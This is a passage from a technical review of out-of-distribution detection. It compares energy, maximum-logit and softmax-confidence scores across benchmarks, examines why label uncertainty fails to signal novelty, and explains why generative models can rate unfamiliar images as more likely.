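The maximum logit alone separates the two pictures just as widely, so the gap does not come from combining all ten logits. Rearranging the identity gives L(x) = f_max(x) − log p_max, which puts the maximum logits at about 11.19 and 7.10. L(x) and the maximum logit can never differ by more than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so the maximum logit is a natural third score to compare with the other two.

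By the same rearrangement, the energy score is the maximum logit plus −log p_max, which is larger when the classifier is less confident. Unfamiliar inputs usually get lower confidence, so this term raises their scores more than those of familiar inputs, whereas a detector needs unfamiliar inputs to score lower. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) reports how much of the energy score comes from the maximum logit. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the share was 97.6% for ordinary ImageNet pictures and 92.3% for unfamiliar ones. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, it was 94.3% and 87.9%.

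### Is the score aligned with input density?

The p(x) in the formula p(x) = exp(L(x)) / Z is the implied density, which the shift freedom allows to differ arbitrarily from the data's density. Liu and colleagues nevertheless rely partly on this formula to conclude that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the energy as a stand-in for −log p(x) in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

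Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises L(x). For an input whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −f_y(x) + L(x), so reducing the loss pushes f_y(x) up. They reason that L(x) must rise too, because the log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the largest logit and the correct class dominates it. This assumes that the classifier already gets the example right. Reducing the loss also pushes L(x) down, because L(x) appears in it with a plus sign, so one has to calculate the net effect.

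Consider one small gradient step of size η on the logits alone. It adds η(1 − p_y) to the correct class's logit and subtracts ηpₖ from each of the others. Raising logit k by a small amount raises L(x) by pₖ times that amount. Adding up these effects gives

ΔL ≈ η (p_y − Σₖ pₖ²)

Suppose the road classifier gives a training picture probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sum of their squares is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the first class is correct, the log-sum-exp changes by (0.6 − 0.46)η = 0.14η, so the picture looks more familiar. If the second class is correct, the change is (0.3 − 0.46)η = −0.16η, so the picture looks less familiar even though it is in the training set.

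The sum of the squared probabilities is an average of the probabilities, each weighted by itself, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A step therefore never lowers the log-sum-exp of a correctly classified example. It usually lowers that of a misclassified one, with exceptions when there are three or more classes and the top ones nearly tie. The changes to the logits always add up to zero, so the mean logit does not change. The log-sum-exp rises only because the logits spread apart as the classifier becomes more confident.

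Suppose the probabilities are accurate, so that among pictures like this one the three classes are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When the third class is correct, the log-sum-exp changes by −0.36η, so the average change is η(0.6 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.36) = 0. Training therefore doesn't raise or lower the score on average, however common such pictures are.

The score is still weakly linked to density. Common kinds of pictures receive more training steps than rare kinds, and while the classifier is still learning them, those steps mostly raise the score. Each step raises it less as the classifier becomes more confident. At probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, a step adds only about 0.01η, so a rare kind of picture that is easy to classify can reach as high a score as a common one. Real training also changes weights that all inputs share, instead of changing one picture's logits.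 If a bicycle shares features with the pedestrians, training that spreads their logits apart will also spread the bicycle's, and no bicycle appears in training to reverse this.

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier, called JEM, to make its implied density fit the data. If the energy score worked because it approximated a density, this training should improve detection. But Liu and colleagues report that JEM's likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.91 for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. JEM's own softmax confidence reached 0.89. The networks also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the signal comes from confidence rather than density.

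### The 2020 results

The main experiment used a WideResNet, a kind of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six sets of unfamiliar images. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 contain photographs of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of patterns. Papers in this field usually give AUROC as a percentage, so 90.9 means 0.909.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
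| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The paper's headline result is an 18-point fall in average FPR95. AUROC rose by less than one point, and it fell on SVHN and Textures. On those two datasets, energy wrongly accepts fewer unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold but ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones less often overall, so it must do worse than softmax confidence at some other thresholds. An engineer who could tolerate more false alarms, and so set a stricter threshold, might have done better with softmax confidence.

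With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average FPR95 went from 80.41 to 73.60 and AUROC from 75.53 to 79.56. The detector still accepted nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar images. A rival method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, had an FPR95 of 54.04 on the same test. (Liu and colleagues got far better results by fine-tuning the network on a large set of outlier images, which is a different method.)

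### Where the score stands now

These early tests used small images, and each paper made its own choices about datasets and tuning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common benchmark to address this. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, it has two "near" sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three "far" sets, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The near sets are those on which detectors did worse. The benchmark also keeps the images used to tune a detector separate from those used to test it, which some earlier work had not done. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods and found that no single method did best across datasets.

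Kim and colleagues ran the three simple scores under this protocol on ten ImageNet classifiers. Five of them are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to relate the patches. The numbers are AUROC, averaged over the five unfamiliar sets.

| Classifier | Type | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 81.21 | 84.00 | 83.71 |
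| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 81.19 | 84.52 | 84.31 |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutional | 79.00 | 81.61 | 81.33 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | convolutional | 79.47 | 74.38 | 66.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 80.33 | 73.80 | 57.63 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 80.62 | 77.08 | 72.05 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 79.33 | 72.15 | 64.20 |
| SwinV2-B | transformer | 81.75 | 78.12 | 72.82 |
| DeiT3-B | transformer | 83.01 | 81.49 | 77.71 |
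| BEiTv2-B | transformer | 83.81 | 81.51 | 78.72 |
| Average | | 80.97 | 78.87 | 73.91 |

Energy beats softmax confidence on three networks and loses on seven, including all five transformers. On ConvNeXt-B it is not far above guessing. The maximum logit beats energy on all ten, as expected if energy's extra term, −log p_max, mostly worsens detection. Softmax confidence also varies much less across networks, from 79 to 84, while energy ranges from 58 to 84.

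The three networks on which energy does well have a last layer of features that comes from a ReLU-type unit and is never negative, whereas the other seven allow negative features. But the networks also differ in their training recipes, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. The drift of the mean logit under some optimisers could also explain why energy does better on some networks than others.

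Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, found a similar pattern with four networks. Energy had the highest AUROC of the three scores on RegNet, a convolutional network, with 92.09 against 87.13 for softmax confidence. It scored lower than softmax confidence on ViT-B/16 (70.70 against 79.78) and on a small Swin transformer (77.27 against 81.53).

Energy can outperform softmax confidence on transformers. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports a vision transformer on which energy reached an average AUROC of 94.9, against 89.4 for softmax confidence, and cut FPR95 from 41.7 to 22.4. That test used a different mix of unfamiliar images. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 94.6, so most of the AUROC gain did not depend on the log-sum-exp.

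Even on CIFAR-10, the advantage reported for energy in 2020 is hard to reproduce consistently. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and found an average FPR95 of 40.38 for energy and 51.72 for softmax confidence. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse for a ResNet-50 on the same six unfamiliar sets, with 48.25 for energy and 37.17 for softmax. In both papers, the AUROCs of the two scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

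Part of this disagreement may come from the definition of FPR95. OpenOOD counts unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, as Gursoy and Mansard explain. Kim and colleagues and Liang and colleagues describe the more common definition, but both followed the OpenOOD protocol, and its software may have computed OpenOOD's version instead. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so it is safer for comparing papers.

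The unfamiliar images in benchmarks often come from a different source than the training set, so a detector can succeed by noticing the change of style. To avoid this, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) assembled 31,807 images from 637 new classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual thousand ImageNet classes come, so both sets of images went through the same collection process. It excluded classes that contain or belong to a known class (frozen dessert, for example, because ice cream is a known class) and classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin.

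The ImageNet-OOD study tested nine detectors, including energy, on 13 network architectures. The newer methods detected new classes only slightly better than softmax confidence did, and they were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In one experiment, the researchers matched images from ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, with images from ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, so that both were similarly far from the training images. Energy and two other detectors responded more strongly to familiar classes in new styles. For the car, this would mean more alarms for pedestrians at dusk than for bicycles in daylight.

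Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the gains previously reported for newer methods to the ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence tends to rank these images low, among the unfamiliar ones. A score that ranks them higher allows a higher threshold while still accepting 95% of ordinary images, so it excludes more unfamiliar images even if it is no better at recognising them. This could account for much of the 2020 result. The CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues misclassified 5.16% of its test images, about the same as the 5% of ordinary images that an FPR95 threshold rejects.

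Whether this counts as progress depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to catch only new classes should accept inputs from known classes even when the classifier gets them wrong, but one meant to catch inputs the classifier is likely to misclassify should flag them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note a consensus among studies taking the second view that no modern detector beats softmax confidence.

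Liang and colleagues more recently tested these scores on ImageNet-OOD using CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. CLIP's logits measure how well an image fits each class name. AUROC was 76.77 for energy, 78.33 for softmax confidence and 78.67 for the maximum logit. All three scores wrongly accepted more than 75% of the new-class images at the 95% threshold.

### Changing which logits count

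Several recent variants also use the logits but combine them differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) notes that the three simple scores differ only in how they treat the logits below the top one. Raising these lower logits makes an input look more in-distribution under the energy score and less so under softmax confidence, but doesn't change the maximum logit score.

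In tests on ImageNet classifiers, softmax confidence, energy and the maximum logit each had the lowest FPR95 on at least one network. Softmax confidence was best on ResNet-50d (77.82%, against 86.06% for energy), energy was best on MobileNetV3 (64.33%, against 74.95% for softmax confidence), and the maximum logit was narrowly best on a Swin transformer. The sign that energy gives to the lower logits is therefore wrong for some networks, and an engineer can't tell which ones from the density interpretation.

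The ATLI method sorts an input's logits and rescales the logit at each rank using that rank's mean and spread on the training data. It then adds to the top logit an average of 100 of the 999 lower-ranked logits, each with a plus or minus sign. ATLI chooses the ranks and signs for each network using artificial unfamiliar examples. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and half are feature vectors drawn from an improbable region around the training data.

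Across six networks, ATLI had an average AUROC of 86.86, compared with 80.66 for energy, 81.89 for the maximum logit and 82.12 for softmax confidence. Much of the improvement came from logits in the middle of the ranking, which belong to classes to which the network assigns low probability. Choosing the ranks separately for each network mattered less. Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network gave an average AUROC of 86.75, although the average FPR95 was 2.4 points higher.

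LogitGap, the score that Liang and colleagues propose, is the average difference between the top logit and the others:

(1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (f_max − fⱼ), summed over the classes other than the top one

For logits of (5, 1, 0), the top logit exceeds the others by 4 and 5, so LogitGap is the average, 4.5. Adding 10, or any other constant, to every logit changes the energy but not LogitGap. LogitGap can be computed from the class probabilities alone, since each difference equals log(p_max / pⱼ). It also equals K/(K − 1) times the gap between the top logit and the mean logit, so if the mean logit is the same for all inputs, LogitGap ranks them exactly as the maximum logit does.

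In practice, Liang and colleagues average over only the highest-ranked logits, typically the top 20%, because the lowest ones barely distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On CLIP with ImageNet as the familiar data, this version averaged an AUROC of 79.23 over three unfamiliar sets, compared with 77.15 for softmax confidence, 76.96 for the maximum logit and 74.80 for energy. On CIFAR-10 it led energy by only 0.6 points. They also prove that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax confidence, but only when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes that threshold is 1,998, and the usual temperature is 1, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary use.

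Gursoy and Mansard tried to improve the energy score. Some classes have systematically larger logits than others, whatever the input, so they subtracted each class's average logit on ordinary images before taking the log-sum-exp. This class-centred energy did no better than the plain version, with an average AUROC over four networks of 81.27, against 81.82. In the same comparison, a simple margin, the top logit minus the average of the next four, reached 83.96. The size of that lead is uncertain because the paper gives two quite different averages, 84.50 and 76.8, for a related score built on the margin. On images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, both scores did poorly, with energy slightly ahead of the margin at 60.97 against 58.86.

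In these results, most of the signal comes from the contrast between the top logit and its competitors. Softmax confidence, the margin and LogitGap all discard the common shift, yet on average match or beat energy in most of the recent ImageNet comparisons. ATLI keeps some of the common shift, but its gains come from choosing how to weigh the logits against each other. A direct test of the common shift would compare the maximum logit with LogitGap computed over all the classes, since the two differ only by the mean logit and a constant factor. The maximum logit would be the better detector if the common shift carried evidence of familiarity.

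## Does label uncertainty show that an input is unfamiliar?

Most of the signal in the logit scores comes from how far the top label's logit exceeds the others. When this gap is small, label uncertainty is high, meaning that the classifier's output does not settle which known label fits the input. Using label uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that it is high for unfamiliar inputs and low for familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both halves of this assumption fail in common situations, and that no better scoring formula can fix it. Their experiments make a strong case against using the logits but a weaker one against using the rest of the network, because its features often contain evidence of unfamiliarity that the logits do not show.

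### What a classifier has to learn

Cross-entropy training rewards a network only for separating its own classes. A network that sorts cats from dogs needs features that differ between the two, such as ear shape, but it does not need a feature for fur or metal, because cats and dogs do not differ in either.

The next premise is that an unfamiliar input can share the features the network did learn. Li and colleagues give the example of showing an airplane to a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. The airplane looks nothing like either animal, but if its tail fin produces the same response in the network as a cat's ear, the network may confidently label it a cat.

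The logits depend on the input only through the last layer of features, h(x). If the airplane has the same features as some cat, it also has the same logits, and therefore the same softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy. The Mahalanobis distance uses h(x) directly, so it is the same too, and no threshold on any of these scores can separate the two inputs.

Li and colleagues add an objection that applies even when the features differ. A familiar picture may be ambiguous between two known classes, and an unfamiliar one may resemble a single known class far more than the others. Label uncertainty is then higher for the familiar picture than for the unfamiliar one, which is the reverse of what a detector needs.

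This reasoning shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. Small networks make them easily. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10 cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A larger network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, classified those three with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

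These networks need few features to separate only two or three classes, so they are close to the worst case for detecting unfamiliar inputs from label uncertainty. A classifier with a thousand classes has to use many more features of each image, so an unfamiliar object is less likely to match a known class on all of them.

### Ambiguous familiar images and clear unfamiliar ones

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet classifiers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, although each has only one official label. The researchers used human annotations from an earlier project to pick out the images that fit more than one label. Several networks were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images. The logit scores separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This figure does not describe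 ordinary performance, because the images were chosen for their ambiguity, but it does show that the scores respond to ambiguity much as they respond to novelty.

Networks can also be certain about unfamiliar inputs. The Textures dataset has a category of striped patterns, which is not an ImageNet class. The networks were as certain about these pictures as about familiar ones, and every logit score performed close to chance at telling the two apart.

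Across 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The averages for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, were also above 60%.

Li and colleagues got worse results with a text classifier, BART, a language model trained on a collection of sentence pairs called Multi-NLI. The classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, the detector accepted 95–96% of the pairs from SNLI, a similar collection based on image captions, and 83–88% of those from QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia text. Random scores would accept 95%, so the detector did no better than chance on SNLI.

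The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the classifier may well label the captions correctly. This is a covariate shift, which label uncertainty is poorly suited to detect. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. Density estimates from language models consistently beat scores based on the classifier's confidence when the background of the text changed, but did worse when its meaning fell outside the known classes.

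A common response to these failures is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's weights. It shrinks as training data accumulate, whereas some pictures stay ambiguous however much data the developers collect. Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, as do ensembles, which measure how much several separately trained networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that it would vanish with unlimited training data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer on top of a fixed network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

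That result depends partly on the model. A single linear layer has few weights, so enough familiar data will determine them. A more flexible model could still have many possible weight settings whose predictions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, so its epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs need not vanish. The objection is strongest against methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain.

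### Do the features contain the evidence?

If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, nothing computed from the network can reveal it. If the features differ but the logits do not reflect the difference, a better detector might reveal it. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of four ImageNet networks. It learned to separate familiar images from one unfamiliar dataset, using examples of the unfamiliar data that a detector would not have in use. They then tested it on held-out images from the same two sources.

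Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar sets. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error. The term is slightly too strong, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary in feature space. A non-linear detector such as the Mahalanobis distance, which allows curved boundaries, could in principle beat it. The result is still good evidence that some unfamiliar images have features very similar to those of familiar ones.

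A second experiment found that most directions in the feature space add noise, which is often a larger problem. When the researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the few dozen or few hundred directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. Choosing directions therefore requires examples of the inputs that the detector is supposed to discover.

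Larger models reduce both problems slowly. The largest of the twelve that Li and colleagues compared was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on 142 million images. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%, which corresponds to an AUROC just under 0.95. The best of six ordinary detectors, including energy, fell well short of that, so most of the difficulty for this model is finding the evidence without knowing what to look for.

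Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same gap using a different signal, the change in a transformer's output when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched that performance.

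Balachandran also shows that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. It was supposed to treat memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on them, and they were among the examples that defined "normal" for the detector. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, because repairing the mislabelled benchmark did not close the gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors.

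The gap can be very wide when all the training images look alike. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers trained on a single domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Because every training image is a tissue slide, recognising that an image is a tissue slide does not help predict its label. They prove that a network that compresses its input as far as possible, while keeping what it needs to predict the labels, discards all information about whether an image is a tissue slide.

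Their experiments tested how much this happens in practice. The table gives the FPR95 of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on some of the colon-tissue classes. The last column is based instead on an image's distance from the training images in the features of an unmodified DINOv2.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Pretrained features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New colon-tissue classes | 59.1 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 67.4 |
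| Chest X-rays | 3.3 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| MNIST digits | 38.2 | 41.1 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.8 | 89.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 96.1 | 98.5 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of eight foreign datasets | 53.0 | 70.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

The energy score was worse at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs than new kinds of colon tissue, although a person can easily tell these photographs from tissue slides. On Textures, it did worse than random scores.

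The Mahalanobis column shows that a distance computed from the same fine-tuned network's features detected most of the foreign images. The features therefore still contained evidence that was mostly missing from the logits. The theorem describes an ideal limit of compression, and Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not reach it.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) links the theorem to neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network with K classes, the features of familiar images vary in only K − 1 directions. The paper calls this geometry ideal for classification but catastrophic for OOD detection, because the network maps domain changes into directions it does not use.

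The pretrained features, by contrast, identified foreign images almost perfectly but were the worst of the four at detecting new classes of colon tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use both networks. They first reject images that are far from the training domain in the pretrained features, then run a detector on the classifier's features. With a nearest-neighbour detector in the second stage, the FPR95 was 0.2% on foreign images and 41.5% on new tissue classes. This works, but it needs a second network, which the implied density was meant to avoid.

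### Why the scores work as well as they do

If classifiers learn nothing about unfamiliar classes, we still need to explain how they can detect such classes with an AUROC of 0.8 on ImageNet. One explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that the maximum logit detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

Each logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the road classifier's logit for "car" adds 2 for wheels, 2 for a windscreen and 1 for headlights, so an ordinary car scores 5. A bicycle has wheels but no windscreen or headlights, so it scores 2. If its logits for the other classes are no higher, its maximum logit is low and the system flags it, even without a feature for pedals or handlebars. Experiments on photographs support this account. Objects from new classes strongly activate fewer features than objects from known ones, and most of the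 drop in the maximum logit comes from features that the network normally finds on the object itself.

The hypothesis also predicts where the scores will fail. A car half hidden behind a wall has no visible windscreen, so its logit drops and it triggers a false alarm. A bicycle next to a parked car goes unnoticed because the car supplies all the familiar features. An electric cart with wheels, a windscreen and headlights scores 5 and passes as a car. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls this last failure, in which new categories that closely resemble known ones get high confidence, the "familiarity trap".

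*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that an aircraft's landing system discard a prediction when the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. This test could catch a confident answer that rests on the wrong features, but it would miss the electric cart, which has the features the network normally relies on.

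Broader training should help, because a network that has learned more distinctions is less likely to confuse a new object with a known one. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of softmax confidence rose almost in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD with little change in accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already seen the classes that were meant to be new. Wider pretraining still benefits developers because it leaves fewer things unfamiliar, but this improvement is weak evidence that the models would detect something that was also missing from their pretraining.

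### Detecting new classes without labels

Training on labels may make a network ignore features it does not need to predict them, but training a detector without labels creates the opposite problem. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) show this in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* and call it label blindness. A network trained on another task keeps the features that help with that task. If those features are independent of the labels, they contain no information about whether an input belongs to a new class.

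Researchers tested this by withholding a quarter of the classes from training in each of three datasets, of facial expressions, car models and dishes of food. The withheld classes looked much like the familiar ones, and a new facial expression could appear on a familiar face. Softmax confidence from an ordinary classifier had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.79. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, scored between 0.52 and 0.64. A detector based on a diffusion model, which fills in hidden parts of an image and measures the errors, scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

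Label uncertainty therefore contains information about new classes, and in this setting it provided more than the label-free methods did. It was still a weak detector, with an FPR95 above 80% on all three datasets. The result also suggests that a density model may be a poor replacement for the logits, because it too learns without labels, and an unfamiliar expression may barely change the density of a photograph of a face.

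General theoretical results also show that a detector has to assume something about the inputs it will receive. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that detection is impossible to learn in several settings and gave conditions under which it is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the negative results. Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a learner that sees only familiar examples cannot in general find the boundary between them, because infinitely many boundaries fit those examples.

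Detection becomes easier if a gap of at least some known distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The learner can then accept every input within τ of a training example, since no unfamiliar input can be that close, and reject the rest. With enough examples, this rule accepts nearly all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties like this, including gaps in the feature space of a suitably trained network. However, as in the cat–dog example, a classifier that keeps only the features it needs can map two images that are far apart to the same point in feature space, leaving no gap between them.

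### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the real purpose of a runtime monitor is to catch the classifier's mistakes rather than new classes. They define a model's scope as the inputs it classifies correctly, and judge a monitor by whether it rejects everything outside that scope.

A classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. At a factor of four, accuracy was 38%, and rejecting them all would be more reasonable. The idea of distribution shift doesn't determine how much brightening, between these two levels, should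 lead to rejection.

A monitor can also accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues used two networks and 27 unfamiliar datasets to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. When the unfamiliar datasets contained new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the shift came from altered images or deliberate attacks.

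The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains, and the share could be far higher in ordinary use. Suppose that 10,000 frames from the car's camera include 10 bicycles, and that the classifier mislabels 5% of the remaining frames, or about 500. A perfect novelty detector would catch the 10 bicycles but miss the other 500 errors, finding only 2% of the mistakes. Label uncertainty is better suited to catching those 500, since many will be blurred or ambiguous. Bishop recommended a threshold on the largest class probability for this purpose.

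Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors, including softmax confidence and energy, and found that how well they detected novelty did not reliably predict which would catch the most errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies these ideas to aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as "at best, a rough proxy" for detecting a model's errors.

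Errors are easier to measure than novelty because developers can compare predictions with known labels. But they can do this only for inputs they have collected and labelled, and a novelty detector is meant for inputs nobody thought to collect. A monitor could therefore catch most of the classifier's mistakes on ordinary and brightened photographs, and do well on error-based tests, but still accept a bicycle as a pedestrian.

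## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely

Training a classifier does not determine the density its logits imply, so an obvious remedy is to train a separate density model, as Bishop proposed. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. This undermined many researchers' expectation that Bishop's approach would work once the models were good enough. Researchers have since offered several explanations for the reversal, only some of which would apply to a classifier's density.

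### How the models work

A generative model learns a distribution and can draw new examples from it. The models discussed here are trained by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it, which means adjusting the weights to raise the average log-density of the training inputs. The density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place lowers it somewhere else. Papers in this area call the density of a single input its likelihood.

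An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, assigns each pixel value a probability based on the pixels before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as generated from hidden numbers called latent variables. One network infers the latent variables from the image, and another turns them back into an image. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible setting of the latent variables, so in practice a VAE gives only a lower bound on it.

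A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length. Training makes these vectors resemble draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one. The likelihood follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles a single number, so that z = 2x, the inputs lie twice as close together as the outputs, and the density at x is twice the density at z. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, consist largely of coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses that part to compute a scale and a shift for the rest, so the inverse and the volume term both take little computation.

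### The reversed ranking

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
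| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 dimensions, or about 3,300 bits in total. The model therefore gives a typical house-number image a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical held-out photograph. Used as a detection score, this density does far worse than guessing. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs of 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP on this pair of datasets. The softmax confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 in tests by Liu and colleagues.

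Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and a VAE. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Glow trained on ImageNet did the same, and it gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 higher likelihoods than ImageNet by smaller margins. The effect runs in only one direction, since Glow trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images with the same value at every pixel had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

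Yet these models never seem to generate house numbers. Their samples look like the training data.

### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

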